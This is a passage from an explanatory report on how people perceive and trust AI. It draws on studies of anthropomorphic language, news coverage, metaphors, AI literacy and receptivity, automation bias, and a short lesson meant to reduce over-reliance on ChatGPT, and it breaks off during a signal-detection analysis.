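According to *AI models as consciousness attributors*, an earlier survey found that people's impressions of whether an LLM was conscious depended less on how much it appeared to know than on whether it reflected on itself or expressed emotion. The same feature could make one person more inclined to see consciousness and another less. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, a 2026 review, lists phrases such as "I might be wrong" among the features that strengthen the impression of consciousness. This could be a problem for designers, because the expressions of doubt that helped participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study judge answers may also make a chatbot seem more like a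 person.

### Which beliefs affect trust

People can think highly of a chatbot's intelligence without believing that it feels anything. In Stone's *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models* (2025), 529 people rated ChatGPT's ability to think above that of infants, animals and robots, but below that of adults. They rated its capacity for experience, which includes feelings, below that of everything except robots.

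Colombatto and colleagues asked 410 participants which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, then showed them advice attributed to ChatGPT and let them change their answers. The advice actually came from people who had taken the test earlier, and it was right about 62% of the time. Participants who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent accepted more of the advice, while those who credited it with more feelings accepted slightly less.

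Participants who thought ChatGPT more likely to be conscious said they trusted it more in general, but they did not follow its advice more often. Researchers who rely on self-reported trust could therefore overestimate how much believing that an AI is conscious leads people to over-rely on it. The result could be different for advice on personal matters, where a capacity for feeling might seem more relevant.

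When the advice contradicted their first answer, participants switched 58% of the time. Their average accuracy hardly changed, from 62.7% before the advice to 63.1% after it, because the advice was about as reliable as they were. Participants who received more accurate advice were no more likely to accept it, and acceptance did not fall as the task went on. They had little chance to learn, since the task never showed them the correct country.

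People who ask a chatbot about something they do not know often cannot tell whether the answer is correct. They can see whether a recipe works, but they may never discover that a date or a legal rule was wrong. In Rainie's survey, 23% of users said they had made a significant mistake or bad decision by relying on information from an LLM. That figure excludes mistakes they did not notice.

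## How news, marketing and fiction shape beliefs about AI

People also form beliefs about AI from what others tell them. A claim typically starts in a research paper or a company announcement, reaches the press, spreads on social media and ends up with someone who cannot check it. It can change at any of these steps.

### From research papers to headlines

Scientists often describe their own systems in human terms. They may write that a model "struggles" with a task when they mean that it scores badly. *AnthroScore* (Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues, 2024) measures this habit. It hides the system's name in a sentence and uses a language model to estimate how likely "he" or "she" is to fill the gap, compared with "it". The score is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so 0 means that a human pronoun and "it" are equally likely, and 1 means that the human pronoun is about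 2.7 times as likely.

The researchers scored the abstracts of about 602,000 papers in computer science and statistics from 2007 to 2023, and of about 55,000 papers on computational linguistics. Human-like language increased over time in both collections, and papers about language models used more of it than other papers. The researchers also scored 13,719 news headlines, with their opening lines, from articles that cited the papers. The headlines used more human-like language than the abstracts in all ten of the largest research fields. This language did not increase significantly in headlines over time, but the headlines contained only about 3,000 relevant sentences, so the researchers could have missed a small increase.

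Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, continued the count to December 2024. They looked for abstracts with at least one sentence in which a human pronoun was the more likely choice. The share of such abstracts rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024. Among papers on LLMs, it rose from just over 40% to 48%.

These scores measure wording, not exaggeration. One high-scoring example in *AnthroScore* is the claim that LLMs "don't actually think", which denies them a human trait. Casual writing also tended to score higher than academic writing, so headlines may score higher partly because of their casual style.

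### Who supplies the news

Company announcements often reach the public with little independent checking. According to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, a 2018 study found that a third of British articles about AI relied on industry sources, nearly twice as many as relied on academics and six times as many as relied on government. Journalists rarely asked whether an AI product was the best way to solve the problem it was meant for. Nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, initiatives or announcements, according to Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*.

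*Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) found a similar pattern in the *New York Times*. In a sample of the paper's AI articles from January to March 2024, 67% of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry. That figure alone does not show bias, since a story about a company will naturally quote its staff. More worryingly, Barakat observed that the experts quoted on what a technology could do were typically industry insiders, while academics and campaigners usually appeared as sceptics. Readers therefore had little help in working out whether the people selling the technology or the people criticising it were right.

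Lack of time is one reason reporters rely on material from public relations agencies and repeat the claims in it, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024). The paper also cites an analysis of five Brazilian technology outlets that each published an average of 50 articles a day.

Many people in the technology industry complain that the press is relentlessly negative about AI and obsessed with killer robots. Nielsen disagrees, citing a review of 30 studies, most of which found largely positive coverage. But much of this research predates ChatGPT. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) analysed 8,924 articles about AI published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East, using two LLMs to identify each story's moral and tone. North American stories were more likely to have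 cautionary morals about risk, greed or bias, and less likely to have morals about progress or cooperation.

The researchers also analysed 4,000 articles that their search had found but that were not mainly about AI. In North America, an AI story had an estimated 33% chance of being negative, compared with 41% for the same organisations' other articles and 13% to 15% for AI stories in other regions. Both complaints about the press are partly right, since a third of the North American AI stories were negative and the rest were not.

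Piper and Pearman also found that North America's lead in cautionary morals shrank from 15 percentage points to 5 when they compared articles with the same tone. They attribute much of the caution to a general habit of negative reporting. This comparison may hide some real concern about AI, because when a story describes an AI system harming someone, the harm probably makes the story both negative and cautionary.

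A story's tone does not show whether it is accurate. An article warning that AI will replace every lawyer next year is negative, but it still exaggerates what AI can do. A cheerful article about a program that detects tumours may be accurate.

### Social media, advertising and fiction

Researchers have less evidence about what happens to a claim on social media. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, analysed millions of newspaper articles and Twitter posts and interviewed 57 AI professionals, some in 2021 and the rest in 2023. They identified three recurring arguments: whether people program AI's abilities or the abilities emerge from large-scale training, whether AI is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to speed up or slow down its development. The professionals found it hard to keep up with new information and to discuss AI with colleagues, friends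 and family. The researchers did not follow particular claims from articles into posts, so their work cannot show how much social media distorts the news.

Advertisers often present chatbots as friends. *Making Sense of GenAI Amidst AI Hype and AI Personalization* (Morris, 2026) describes commercials and billboards in which chatbots help people cook, exercise or decorate their homes. Morris argues that such advertising and chatbots' personalised replies reinforce each other, because people who trust a chatbot more readily believe grand claims about it. This is plausible, but Morris does not test it.

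Fiction gives people ideas of what an intelligent machine would be like. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* complained that the best-known stories about AI were invented by science-fiction authors and distract the public from what the technology can do now. One cited the Pinocchio story, in which an artificial being wants to become human, as Commander Data does in *Star Trek*. These are the experts' opinions, and the public may be less influenced by films than they fear, since few Americans in Pew's survey first thought of robots or science fiction when asked about AI. But someone who thinks first of ChatGPT may still expect it to behave like a robot in a film.

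### What people compare AI to

A metaphor describes an unfamiliar thing as if it were a familiar one, and listeners then draw conclusions that nobody has stated. Calling AI a tool suggests that its user is in control and responsible for the results. Calling it a genie suggests that it has enormous power and may grant wishes in ways people regret. Calling it a thief suggests that someone has lost their work or their living, and calling it a companion suggests that it cares about the person it talks to. A metaphor can be useful for one question and misleading for another. The tool metaphor is a good reminder of who is responsible, but someone who pictures a hammer will not expect an AI system to carry out a long task by itself.

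*From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025) is a study in which 12,933 Americans described AI with a metaphor of their own. The researchers recruited about 1,000 people online in each of 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024, in samples that matched the US population by age, gender, ethnicity and education. Participants completed the sentence "AI is like…", gave a reason, and then answered questions about whether they trusted AI and planned to use it. The researchers dropped 276 answers that closely resembled ChatGPT's own and kept 11,790. They used software to group the answers by meaning, then merged the groups by hand into 20 common metaphors. The table lists ten of them.

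| Metaphor | Share of answers | Change over the period |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 10% | No clear change |
| Brain | 10% | No clear change |
| Search engine | 9% | Fell |
| Assistant | 8% | Rose |
| Computer | 7% | Fell |
| Genie | 4% | No clear change |
| Teacher | 3% | Rose |
| Friend | 2% | Rose |
| God | 1% | Rose |
| Thief | 0.5% | No clear change |

The share of human-like metaphors, measured with AnthroScore, rose by 34% over the period. The researchers also scored each answer's warmth and competence by comparing it with lists of words that people associate with those qualities. Average warmth rose by 41% and competence fell by 8%. The directions of these changes are more informative than their sizes, because a score of zero does not mean that a person sees no warmth or competence.

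Competence scores fell while the models improved, which is closer to the public dismissing AI than falling for hype. Some of the additional human-like metaphors may also be accurate. Someone who called AI an assistant may have been describing the jobs it did, without believing that it had a mind. AnthroScore counts "AI is a teacher" as human-like only because "he is a teacher" sounds more natural than "it is a teacher".

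People who compared AI to a god or a brain trusted it more, and people who compared it to a thief trusted it less. Demographics, time and frequency of AI use explained 12% of the variation in trust. The 20 metaphors explained another 3%, and scores for warmth, competence and human-likeness explained a further 6%. The metaphors may not have caused the trust or distrust, since someone who already distrusts AI is more likely to call it a thief. Measuring a metaphor's effect on trust requires an experiment in which researchers choose which message people see.

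### What a message can change

A message can change what people believe AI can do, how they feel about it, or which issues they think are important. It can have some of these effects without the others. Someone who reads that AI helped design a weapon may come to believe AI is more capable and dislike it more, but still think job losses are the most important problem.

Human-like wording had little effect on readers' beliefs about AI in an experiment reported in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026). Americans read seven or eight pages of neutral articles about either LLMs or recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films. The researchers had edited these articles into two versions with the same content but different wording. For example, one version mentioned how LLMs "think and make the decisions they do", while the other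 mentioned the mechanisms behind them. Before and after reading, participants answered questions such as who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of it, and whether it will match doctors and teachers. The analysis covered 815 people who had passed a reading test, including 97 who read a different set of articles about AI catastrophes.

With the two technologies combined, the results favoured no difference between the versions on 12 of 13 measures and were inconclusive on the other. This is good evidence that changing the wording of a few articles makes little immediate difference. It does not rule out an effect from years of exposure, and participants had probably seen many descriptions of AI as human-like before the experiment.

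The articles about catastrophes made readers less positive about AI's effect on society. The data were about 147,000 times as likely if readers' views had changed as if they had not. Readers also became less confident in safety testing, although this evidence is weaker because the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after. The results favoured no change on a combined measure of whether AI would match or replace human workers and whether people would want it to.

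More explicit messages can change what people think an LLM is. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that people who watched a short video presenting LLMs as companions attributed more mental capacities to LLMs than other participants did.

Studies of feelings have to separate how people feel about a message from how they feel about its subject. In *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), participants rated positive news articles about workplace robots more favourably than negative ones, especially on emotional questions. The ratings show that they noticed the tone, but someone can dislike a gloomy article without changing their opinion of robots.

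### Do warnings about extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics argue that warnings about AI destroying humanity draw attention away from harms it already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with a total of 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI, while a control group read none. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in content but not in style.

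Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. Existential-risk headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower ratings of immediate risks. In the second experiment, the rated impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, though this narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. There was no such fall in the third, larger experiment. In every group, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

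In the capability question, people rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem, so a higher rating could mean that they thought AI was more powerful or that they thought a disaster was more likely. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after the first experiment and added the separate questions about likelihood and impact.

Separate ratings also cannot fully show whether attention shifts. Suppose someone rates their concern about present harms at 8 and about extinction at 4, and divides their attention in the same proportions, so present harms get 67% of it. If frightening headlines raise concern about extinction to 5, present harms get only 62%, even though concern about them has not changed. The effect could be larger for a newspaper with limited space or a regulator with a fixed budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts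 Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but considers the effect on institutions, funding and regulation an open question.

### Do companies gain from talk of powerful AI?

Companies have a reason to exaggerate what AI can do, because impressive products attract customers and investors. Morris argues that stories of doom can help them too, since a technology that could end the world must be extraordinarily powerful. On this view, an executive's warning about extinction also promotes the company's products.

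*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions the steps of the argument that talk of extinction fuels hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. Investment and warnings increased together, but ChatGPT could have caused both by showing people what AI could do. More investment would also not necessarily make people ignore present harms, though the paper accepts that executives who oppose regulation and promote self-regulation could distract from them. Even if ChatGPT caused most of the investment, companies' warnings could have added to it, so the critics could still be partly right.

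Even a clear financial motive does not make a claim false. If a company would call its new model powerful whether or not it was, the announcement is almost no evidence either way, and the listener needs an independent test. Treating the motive as proof that the model is weak would be response bias.

Defenders of the companies also reply that many company forecasts that sounded like marketing at the time turned out to be roughly right. Forecasts from outside the companies show that bold predictions can be sound. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey in which the middle forecast was that AI would score 40% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems. The actual score was 40.7%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, AI beat the middle forecast by 20 percentage points.

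## Whether people who know more are harder to impress

In the seven studies in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) mostly found that people who know less about AI are keener to use it. Most people expect the opposite. When the researchers asked 301 people online whether those who know more about AI want to use it more, about 64% said yes, 17% said such people want to use it less, and 19% saw no relationship. All 36 executives they surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim new AI products at customers with higher AI literacy.

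They measured receptivity, which is willingness to use AI or have it do a task, and is different from believing that AI is capable. Someone can think a chatbot writes excellent poems and still prefer poems by people.

### The tests and the seven studies

Tully and colleagues tested people's knowledge instead of asking them to rate it. They wrote a 25-question test with advice from data scientists, programmers and ChatGPT. Its questions cover, for example, what training data is for and where a web service stores data that is "in the cloud". For a separate 17-question test, they had two chatbots write a multiple-choice question for each AI literacy skill on a published list. In one question, people pick which of four things does not use AI, and the correct answer is a basic calculator.

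Neither test covers how a chatbot produces its answers, and the longer one includes questions about American health privacy law and payment card security. People with a cautious view of AI also have an advantage on some questions. For full marks on the 17-question test, a person has to say that AI typically excels at pattern recognition and not at creativity. Someone who expects more of AI loses a mark and may also want AI to do more tasks, which would create a link between low scores and receptivity. This cannot be the main explanation, because the link remained when the researchers used only the ten technical questions from that test.

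The table shows the main results. In Studies 2 to 7, the coefficient (B) is the expected difference in receptivity for each additional correct answer on the test. A negative number means people who knew more were less receptive.

| Study | Participants | Measure of receptivity | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 countries | Percentage agreeing with four statements about AI products | −8.80 (per unit of the logarithm of national AI expertise) |
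| 2 | 234 undergraduates | Willingness to use a chatbot for assignments (1–5) | −0.05 |
| 3 | 401 online workers | Past use of five kinds of AI tool (1–5) | −0.09 |
| 4 | 1,006 US adults | Preference for AI over a person on five tasks (1–7) | −0.10 |
| 5 | 1,000 online participants | Agreement with the statements from Study 1 (1–7) | −0.04 |
| 6 | 1,099 online workers | Preference for AI over a person on 26 tasks (1–7) | −0.05 |
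| 7 | 1,006 members of a consumer panel | Preference for AI over a person on ten tasks (1–7) | −0.12 or +0.08, depending on the tasks |

These differences are modest. In Study 4, two people whose scores were five answers apart would differ by about half a point on the seven-point scale. The published statistics imply that literacy accounted for about 10% of the variation in receptivity in that study, but only 0.5% in Study 5.

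Study 1 measured a country's AI literacy by combining the number of people with AI job titles, programming activity and online coursework, rather than by testing people. A country with twice the score had receptivity about 6 percentage points lower, or just under 4 after adjusting for income, education and life expectancy. But a country can have many AI engineers and a public that knows little about AI, so this comparison is weak evidence about individuals.

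In Study 2, students saw a one-page report about a recent war, written by what the paper calls ChatGPT-3. They then rated how much they would use the chatbot for four assignments, from not at all to handing in its work unchanged. The researchers argue that different expectations of the chatbot's writing are unlikely to explain the result, because everyone saw the same example. But students who knew more may have noticed more faults in it. They may also have been stronger students who needed less help, and the study did not measure academic ability. Chatbots write much better now, so the result may not apply to today's students.

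The result of Study 3 depends heavily on the kind of tool. Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, reanalysed the data separately for writing assistants such as ChatGPT and for the other four tools (image generators, productivity tools, website design services and health apps). The table gives the estimated chance that a person had not used a tool in the past six months.

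| | Very low test score | Very high test score |
|---|---|---|
| Writing assistants | 27% | 35% |
| Other AI tools | 50% | 82% |

The difference for writing assistants could be due to chance. It became larger and statistically significant when Inouzhe Valdes used the original paper's control variables, so it may well be real, but the result depends on which controls are used. The question's wording may explain part of the larger difference for the other tools. It gave Canva and Headspace as examples of AI-powered services, and people who knew less about AI might have been more likely to count any design or meditation app.

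### AI seen as magical

Tully and colleagues attribute their results to how AI appears to people who do not know how it works. When a machine does something that seems to need a human quality, such as a sense of humour, these people may see it as magical, feel awe and want to use it. People are less impressed if they know that a program can use pattern matching to predict which jokes someone will enjoy. Weizenbaum hoped that explaining ELIZA would have the same effect.

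Higher scorers were harder to impress in this sense. In Study 4, participants rated statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry", and each extra correct answer on the test went with a rating 0.09 points lower on a seven-point scale. In Study 5, higher scorers also reported less awe (B = −0.14).

The researchers used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the link between literacy and receptivity magic accounts for. They estimated how much magic ratings fall with each extra correct answer and how much receptivity rises with magic ratings among people with the same test score, then multiplied the two. In Study 4, the result was between −0.01 and −0.03, compared with −0.10 for the whole link, so magic accounted for roughly 10 to 30% of it. In Study 5, the whole link was only −0.04, and magic and awe together accounted for at least half of it.

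If the theory is right, the link should disappear for tasks that do not seem to need human qualities. In Study 7, the researchers randomly gave each participant one of two lists of ten tasks. One list had creative or caring tasks, such as writing an opinionated editorial, inventing a fusion dish or counselling dying patients. The other had analytical tasks from the same fields, such as checking a news outlet's facts, scaling up a recipe or analysing medical test results. Higher scorers were less willing than lower scorers to have AI do the creative and caring tasks (B = −0.12), but more willing for the analytical ones (B = +0.08).

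People who knew more therefore distinguished more sharply between kinds of task. On average, receptivity was 1.17 points higher for the analytical list. The coefficients imply a gap of about 0.6 points among people who scored one standard deviation below average on the test, and about 1.7 points among those who scored one standard deviation above. Study 7 can't show whether the wider gap reflects better judgment, because it recorded preferences, and wanting a person to counsel the dying is neither correct nor incorrect. Greater willingness to use AI for analytical tasks can also be unwise, for example when a system that invents sources is used to check facts.

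The reversal also fits a simpler explanation than magic. People who have studied computing may have learned that machines are good at calculation and bad at creative work, and may choose accordingly, even if that rule is no longer accurate.

In a supplementary experiment, the researchers tried to change how magical AI seemed. They described AI-generated music to 1,032 US adults as either "enchanting and magical" or "practical and efficient", and asked how likely they were to use AI to write a song for a friend's birthday. Average willingness differed by 0.02 points on a seven-point scale between the two descriptions. The link between literacy and willingness was somewhat stronger after the magical description, as the theory predicts, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment does not refute the theory, because praise for AI's efficiency may have raised interest as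 much as praise for its magic.

### What the headlines missed

The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) summarised the research for marketers. The journal's press release, by Marilyn Stone, had the headline *Viewing AI as Magical Sparks Adoption Among Less Tech-Savvy Consumers*. "Sparks" implies a cause that the studies did not establish. "Less tech-savvy" is also misleading, because people in Study 3 who were generally readier to adopt new technology used AI more.

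Neither Study 5 nor a follow-up to Study 6 suggests that knowing more about AI lowers people's belief in its abilities. In Study 5, participants rated how capable AI was of seven tasks, including composing a song, driving a car and piloting a plane. Each extra correct answer on the literacy test was associated with a capability rating 0.07 points higher on a seven-point scale. Higher scorers were also less afraid of AI's effects on humanity (B = −0.09). In the follow-up to Study 6, 203 people rated AI's capability on 26 tasks, and the researchers found no clear link between these ratings and literacy (B = 0.01, 95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.04).

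The marketing association warns that emphasising AI's magic may cause consumers to overestimate what it can do. That could happen, but the people who scored lower in Study 5 rated AI as less capable even though they saw it as more magical.

Higher capability ratings are not necessarily more accurate. None of the seven tasks in Study 5 was clearly beyond AI's abilities, so someone who believed every claim about AI would have given the same high ratings as someone who knew what the systems could do.

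People who thought AI less capable and more frightening were also more willing to use it, which may seem odd because belief in AI's usefulness normally goes with greater willingness. *The Role of Trust and Attitudes In the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence* (Samaniego Cho, Hainselin and colleagues, 2026) combined 40 studies and found that people who expected AI to be useful tended to trust it and view it more favourably, and so were more inclined to use it. In Study 5, the link between low literacy and receptivity became stronger when Tully and colleagues took beliefs about AI's capability and danger into account, which suggests that those beliefs had partly hidden the link.

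### Why these studies cannot predict the effect of a lesson

People who score well on an AI test differ from low scorers in many other ways. In Study 3, AI literacy correlated at 0.51 with general knowledge of subjects such as history and biology. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for this, as well as for gender, desire for independence and readiness to adopt technology, but they could not adjust for everything. For example, someone who learned about AI through years of work in software may be reluctant to use it because of what they saw there, and an afternoon's lesson would not give others that experience.

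Mediation analysis has the same weakness. It assumes that knowledge affects how magical AI seems, and that this in turn affects people's willingness to use it. The results would be the same if people who already liked AI were more inclined to call it magical.

Careless answers could also produce part of the pattern. Someone who clicks at random will score badly on the test and average around the middle of a preference scale. If attentive people mostly want humans to do creative tasks and AI to do analytical ones, careless participants will seem unusually keen on AI for creative tasks and unusually reluctant to use it for analytical ones, much like the low scorers in Study 7. But the link in Study 2 was still significant when Tully and colleagues excluded the 42% of students who had failed an attention check, so carelessness is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

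The researchers acknowledge that they measured literacy without trying to change it, and they call for studies of how AI education affects receptivity. They still suggest that efforts to demystify AI may make it less appealing. This hypothesis is reasonable, but testing it requires an experiment that teaches some people about AI and not others.

### Experience, training and trust

Other research has found that people with more AI experience or training rely on AI more or trust it more. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, each participant identified ten aircraft. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and the participant could switch to it. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation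 was right.

Horowitz and Kahn also scored each participant's background in AI. Two quiz questions made up a fifth of the score, self-reported familiarity with AI two-fifths, and experience with programming or AI applications two-fifths. According to the paper, participants with the least background had a 20% chance of switching after an AI recommendation. The chance rose to 25% in the middle of the scale and fell to 16% at the top. They compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand.

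Switching probably falls less among the most experienced people than these figures suggest. The published coefficients imply a switching rate of 16% for a background score of 1, but the highest score any participant achieved was 0.86, which implies a rate of about 19%. The most experienced participants therefore switched about as often as the least experienced.

Switching is sensible when the recommendation is right, so these rates do not measure over-reliance. The researchers also checked whether switches corrected a mistake or introduced one. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% for those with little AI background to nearly 70% for those with the most. Someone whose first answers were right half the time would get 50% by switching blindly. Unless participants with more AI background had more mistakes to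 correct, they were better at telling good advice from bad.

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, conducted for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. About 60% of people who reported some AI training were willing to trust AI systems, compared with fewer than 40% of those who reported none. Training could mean a university course, instruction at work or informal learning, and the survey did not test what anyone had learned.

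Income and country could explain much of this difference. Among people with high incomes, 70% had AI training, compared with 18% of those with low incomes, and high earners were about twice as likely to trust AI. Training was more common in emerging economies such as India than in advanced ones such as Germany (50% to 32%), and so was trust (57% to 39%).

Gillespie and colleagues also built a statistical model of trust that included several factors at once. Their measure of knowledge combined training, self-rated knowledge and skill, and awareness that common technologies such as social media use AI. Knowledge was only weakly linked to trust once the model included the other factors. Its weight was 0.11, compared with 0.23 for expected benefits and 0.62 for confidence in laws and institutions. The researchers call these factors "drivers" of trust, although they also say that their correlations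 do not show causes.

### Why the findings differ

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different things.

| Research | Measure of knowledge | Outcome | Result for people with more knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tully and colleagues, Studies 2–6 | Test | Willingness to use AI | Lower |
| Tully and colleagues, Study 7, analytical tasks | Test | Willingness to use AI | Higher |
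| Tully and colleagues, Study 5 | Test | Belief in AI's abilities | Higher |
| Tully and colleagues, follow-up to Study 6 | Test | Belief in AI's abilities | No clear difference |
| Horowitz and Kahn | Short quiz, familiarity and experience | Switching to AI's answer | Higher, then lower |
| Gillespie and colleagues | Mostly self-reports | Trust in AI | Higher |

Whether people who know more are harder to impress depends on which outcome is measured. In Study 5, people who scored higher on the test were less willing to use AI but thought it more capable. Use and trust can also move in opposite directions. In the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share of employees who used AI at work rose from 54% to 67%, while their average trust in it for work fell from 4.5 to 4.3.

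Self-ratings, which are only weakly related to test scores, may explain some of the remaining disagreement. A person who is confident with technology may claim both to know a lot about AI and to trust it. *A Bayesian meta-analysis of the association between AI literacy and self-efficacy* (Wan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) combined 36 studies of university students, with 25,251 participants in total. AI literacy correlated at 0.495 with self-efficacy, or belief in one's own ability to succeed. The correlation was larger in studies that used certain self-rating questionnaires than in those that used objective tests. Because the outcome was confidence in oneself rather than in AI, this shows only that the size of a correlation can depend on how researchers measure literacy. The problem affects much of the field, since most of the 39 studies in Jones's review of AI literacy in higher education relied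 on self-reports and few used objective tests.

Horowitz and Kahn's data allow a rough comparison of the two kinds of measure within one experiment. As self-reported familiarity increased, the chance of switching to the AI's answer rose to a peak of 29% and then fell. It followed the same pattern with quiz results, peaking at 25%. This suggests that self-reports do not always reverse a result. But the quiz had only two questions, and just 25 of the 9,016 participants got both completely right, so there is very little evidence about how the most knowledgeable people behaved.

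## Teaching how AI systems work

Several groups of researchers have run experiments in which some people receive a lesson about AI and others do not.

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) describes two encouraging early experiments. Chiang and Yin (2021) found that people accepted fewer wrong recommendations after reading a short warning that AI performs worse on unfamiliar data. Morrill and Noetel (2023) reported that a five-minute text about AI reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. Both used simulated AI systems, and LLMs might be harder to judge because they write a fluent argument for whatever answer they give.

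### A four-minute text about ChatGPT

In October 2024, Puppart and Aru tried a similar text on Estonian pupils in their last year of school. Of the 72 schools they invited, ten took part, and the final analysis covered 36 pupils. Seventeen of these pupils, chosen at random, received a short general introduction to ChatGPT, which took them about a minute to read. The other 19 received the same introduction plus a lesson, and spent 4.3 minutes on the whole text.

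The lesson explained that ChatGPT works by predicting the next word. For example, "furry" is more likely than "bottle" to follow "The dog is". It then gave advice on writing prompts and a long list of ChatGPT's weaknesses, with screenshots of it making mistakes in arithmetic and history. The lesson also warned that ChatGPT sounds confident when it is wrong, and that it can explain quantum physics correctly and then fail at a simple logic problem.

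All the pupils then worked through eight mathematics puzzles. Each came with a screenshot of a solution by GPT-4o, and half of the solutions were wrong. Pupils decided whether to use ChatGPT's answer and, if not, chose from four others.

Pupils who had read the lesson accepted 48.7% of the wrong answers, compared with 55.9% in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they also rejected 36.8% of the right answers, compared with 19.1% in the control group, a statistically significant difference. In eight decisions about whether to use ChatGPT's answer, they made 3.4 mistakes on average, and the control group made 3.0.

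With so few pupils, both effects are very uncertain. The published averages and standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval for over-reliance that runs from a fall of 27 percentage points to a rise of 13. For under-reliance, it runs from a rise of 2 points to a rise of 33. The paper's title is therefore too strong. The experiment did not find that the lesson reduced over-reliance, but it could have missed a large reduction.

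The design of the test may also have inflated the measured rate of under-reliance. The list of other answers never included ChatGPT's own, so a pupil who clicked "no" to solve the puzzle alone could not get it right if ChatGPT had been right. The researchers counted that pupil as under-reliant, even if the pupil did not particularly distrust ChatGPT and just wanted to do the work. The lesson may have encouraged this by ending with the reminder that ChatGPT is "not a replacement for thinking". Its more practical tips were to ask the same question several times, ask for the reasoning and check facts elsewhere, but pupils could not use the first two because they had a screenshot instead of a chatbot.

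Puppart and Aru also excluded five pupils for reading the lesson in under 30 seconds. This rule could only remove pupils from the lesson group, so it may have left that group with more careful pupils. Across the whole sample, pupils who took longer over their decisions accepted fewer wrong answers and rejected more right ones, as the lesson appeared to make pupils do. However, the two groups took about the same time to decide, so the exclusions probably explain little of the difference between them.

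It is also unclear what the pupils learned, because Puppart and Aru asked them to rate how much better informed they felt but did not test them. The lesson group gave higher ratings than the control group for how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely, but hardly higher ratings for its limitations, although the lesson had covered these at length. The pupils may already have known that ChatGPT makes mistakes.

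Knowing this in general did little to help pupils spot particular mistakes. In one solution, ChatGPT calculated that an object weighed minus 200 grams, and 19 of the 36 pupils accepted its answer. When pupils did reject a wrong answer, they then chose the right one 22 times out of 69, or 32%, only slightly more than the 25% expected from guessing.

### Separating discernment from suspicion

Researchers can use signal detection theory to work out whether a lesson has changed people's discernment, their response bias or both. The theory assumes that every answer seems plausible to some degree, and that a person accepts the answers that seem plausible enough. Right answers seem more plausible on average, but some wrong answers seem more plausible than some right ones. Discernment is the distance between the average plausibility of right and wrong answers. Response bias depends on how plausible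 an answer has to seem before the person accepts it.

Let H be the share of right answers that people accept and F the share of wrong answers that they accept. The two measures are:

- discernment: d' = z(H) − z(F)
- response bias: c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. If people accept right and wrong answers equally often, d' is 0. The value of c is negative if they lean towards accepting answers and positive if they lean towards rejecting them.

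Subtracting F from H can be misleading, because the result also depends on how cautious people are. Someone with a d' of 1 and no bias accepts 69% of right answers and 31% of wrong ones, a gap of 38 percentage points. Someone with the same d' who leans heavily towards accepting (c = −1) accepts 93% and 69%, a gap of 24 points.

Puppart and Aru did not calculate d' or c, but their published averages are enough for an illustration.

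| | Control group | Lesson group |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (H) | 80.9% | 63.2% |
| Wrong answers accepted (F) | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| z(H) | 0.874 | 0.336 |
| z(F) | 0.148 | −0.033 |
| Discernment (d') | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.51 | −0.15 |

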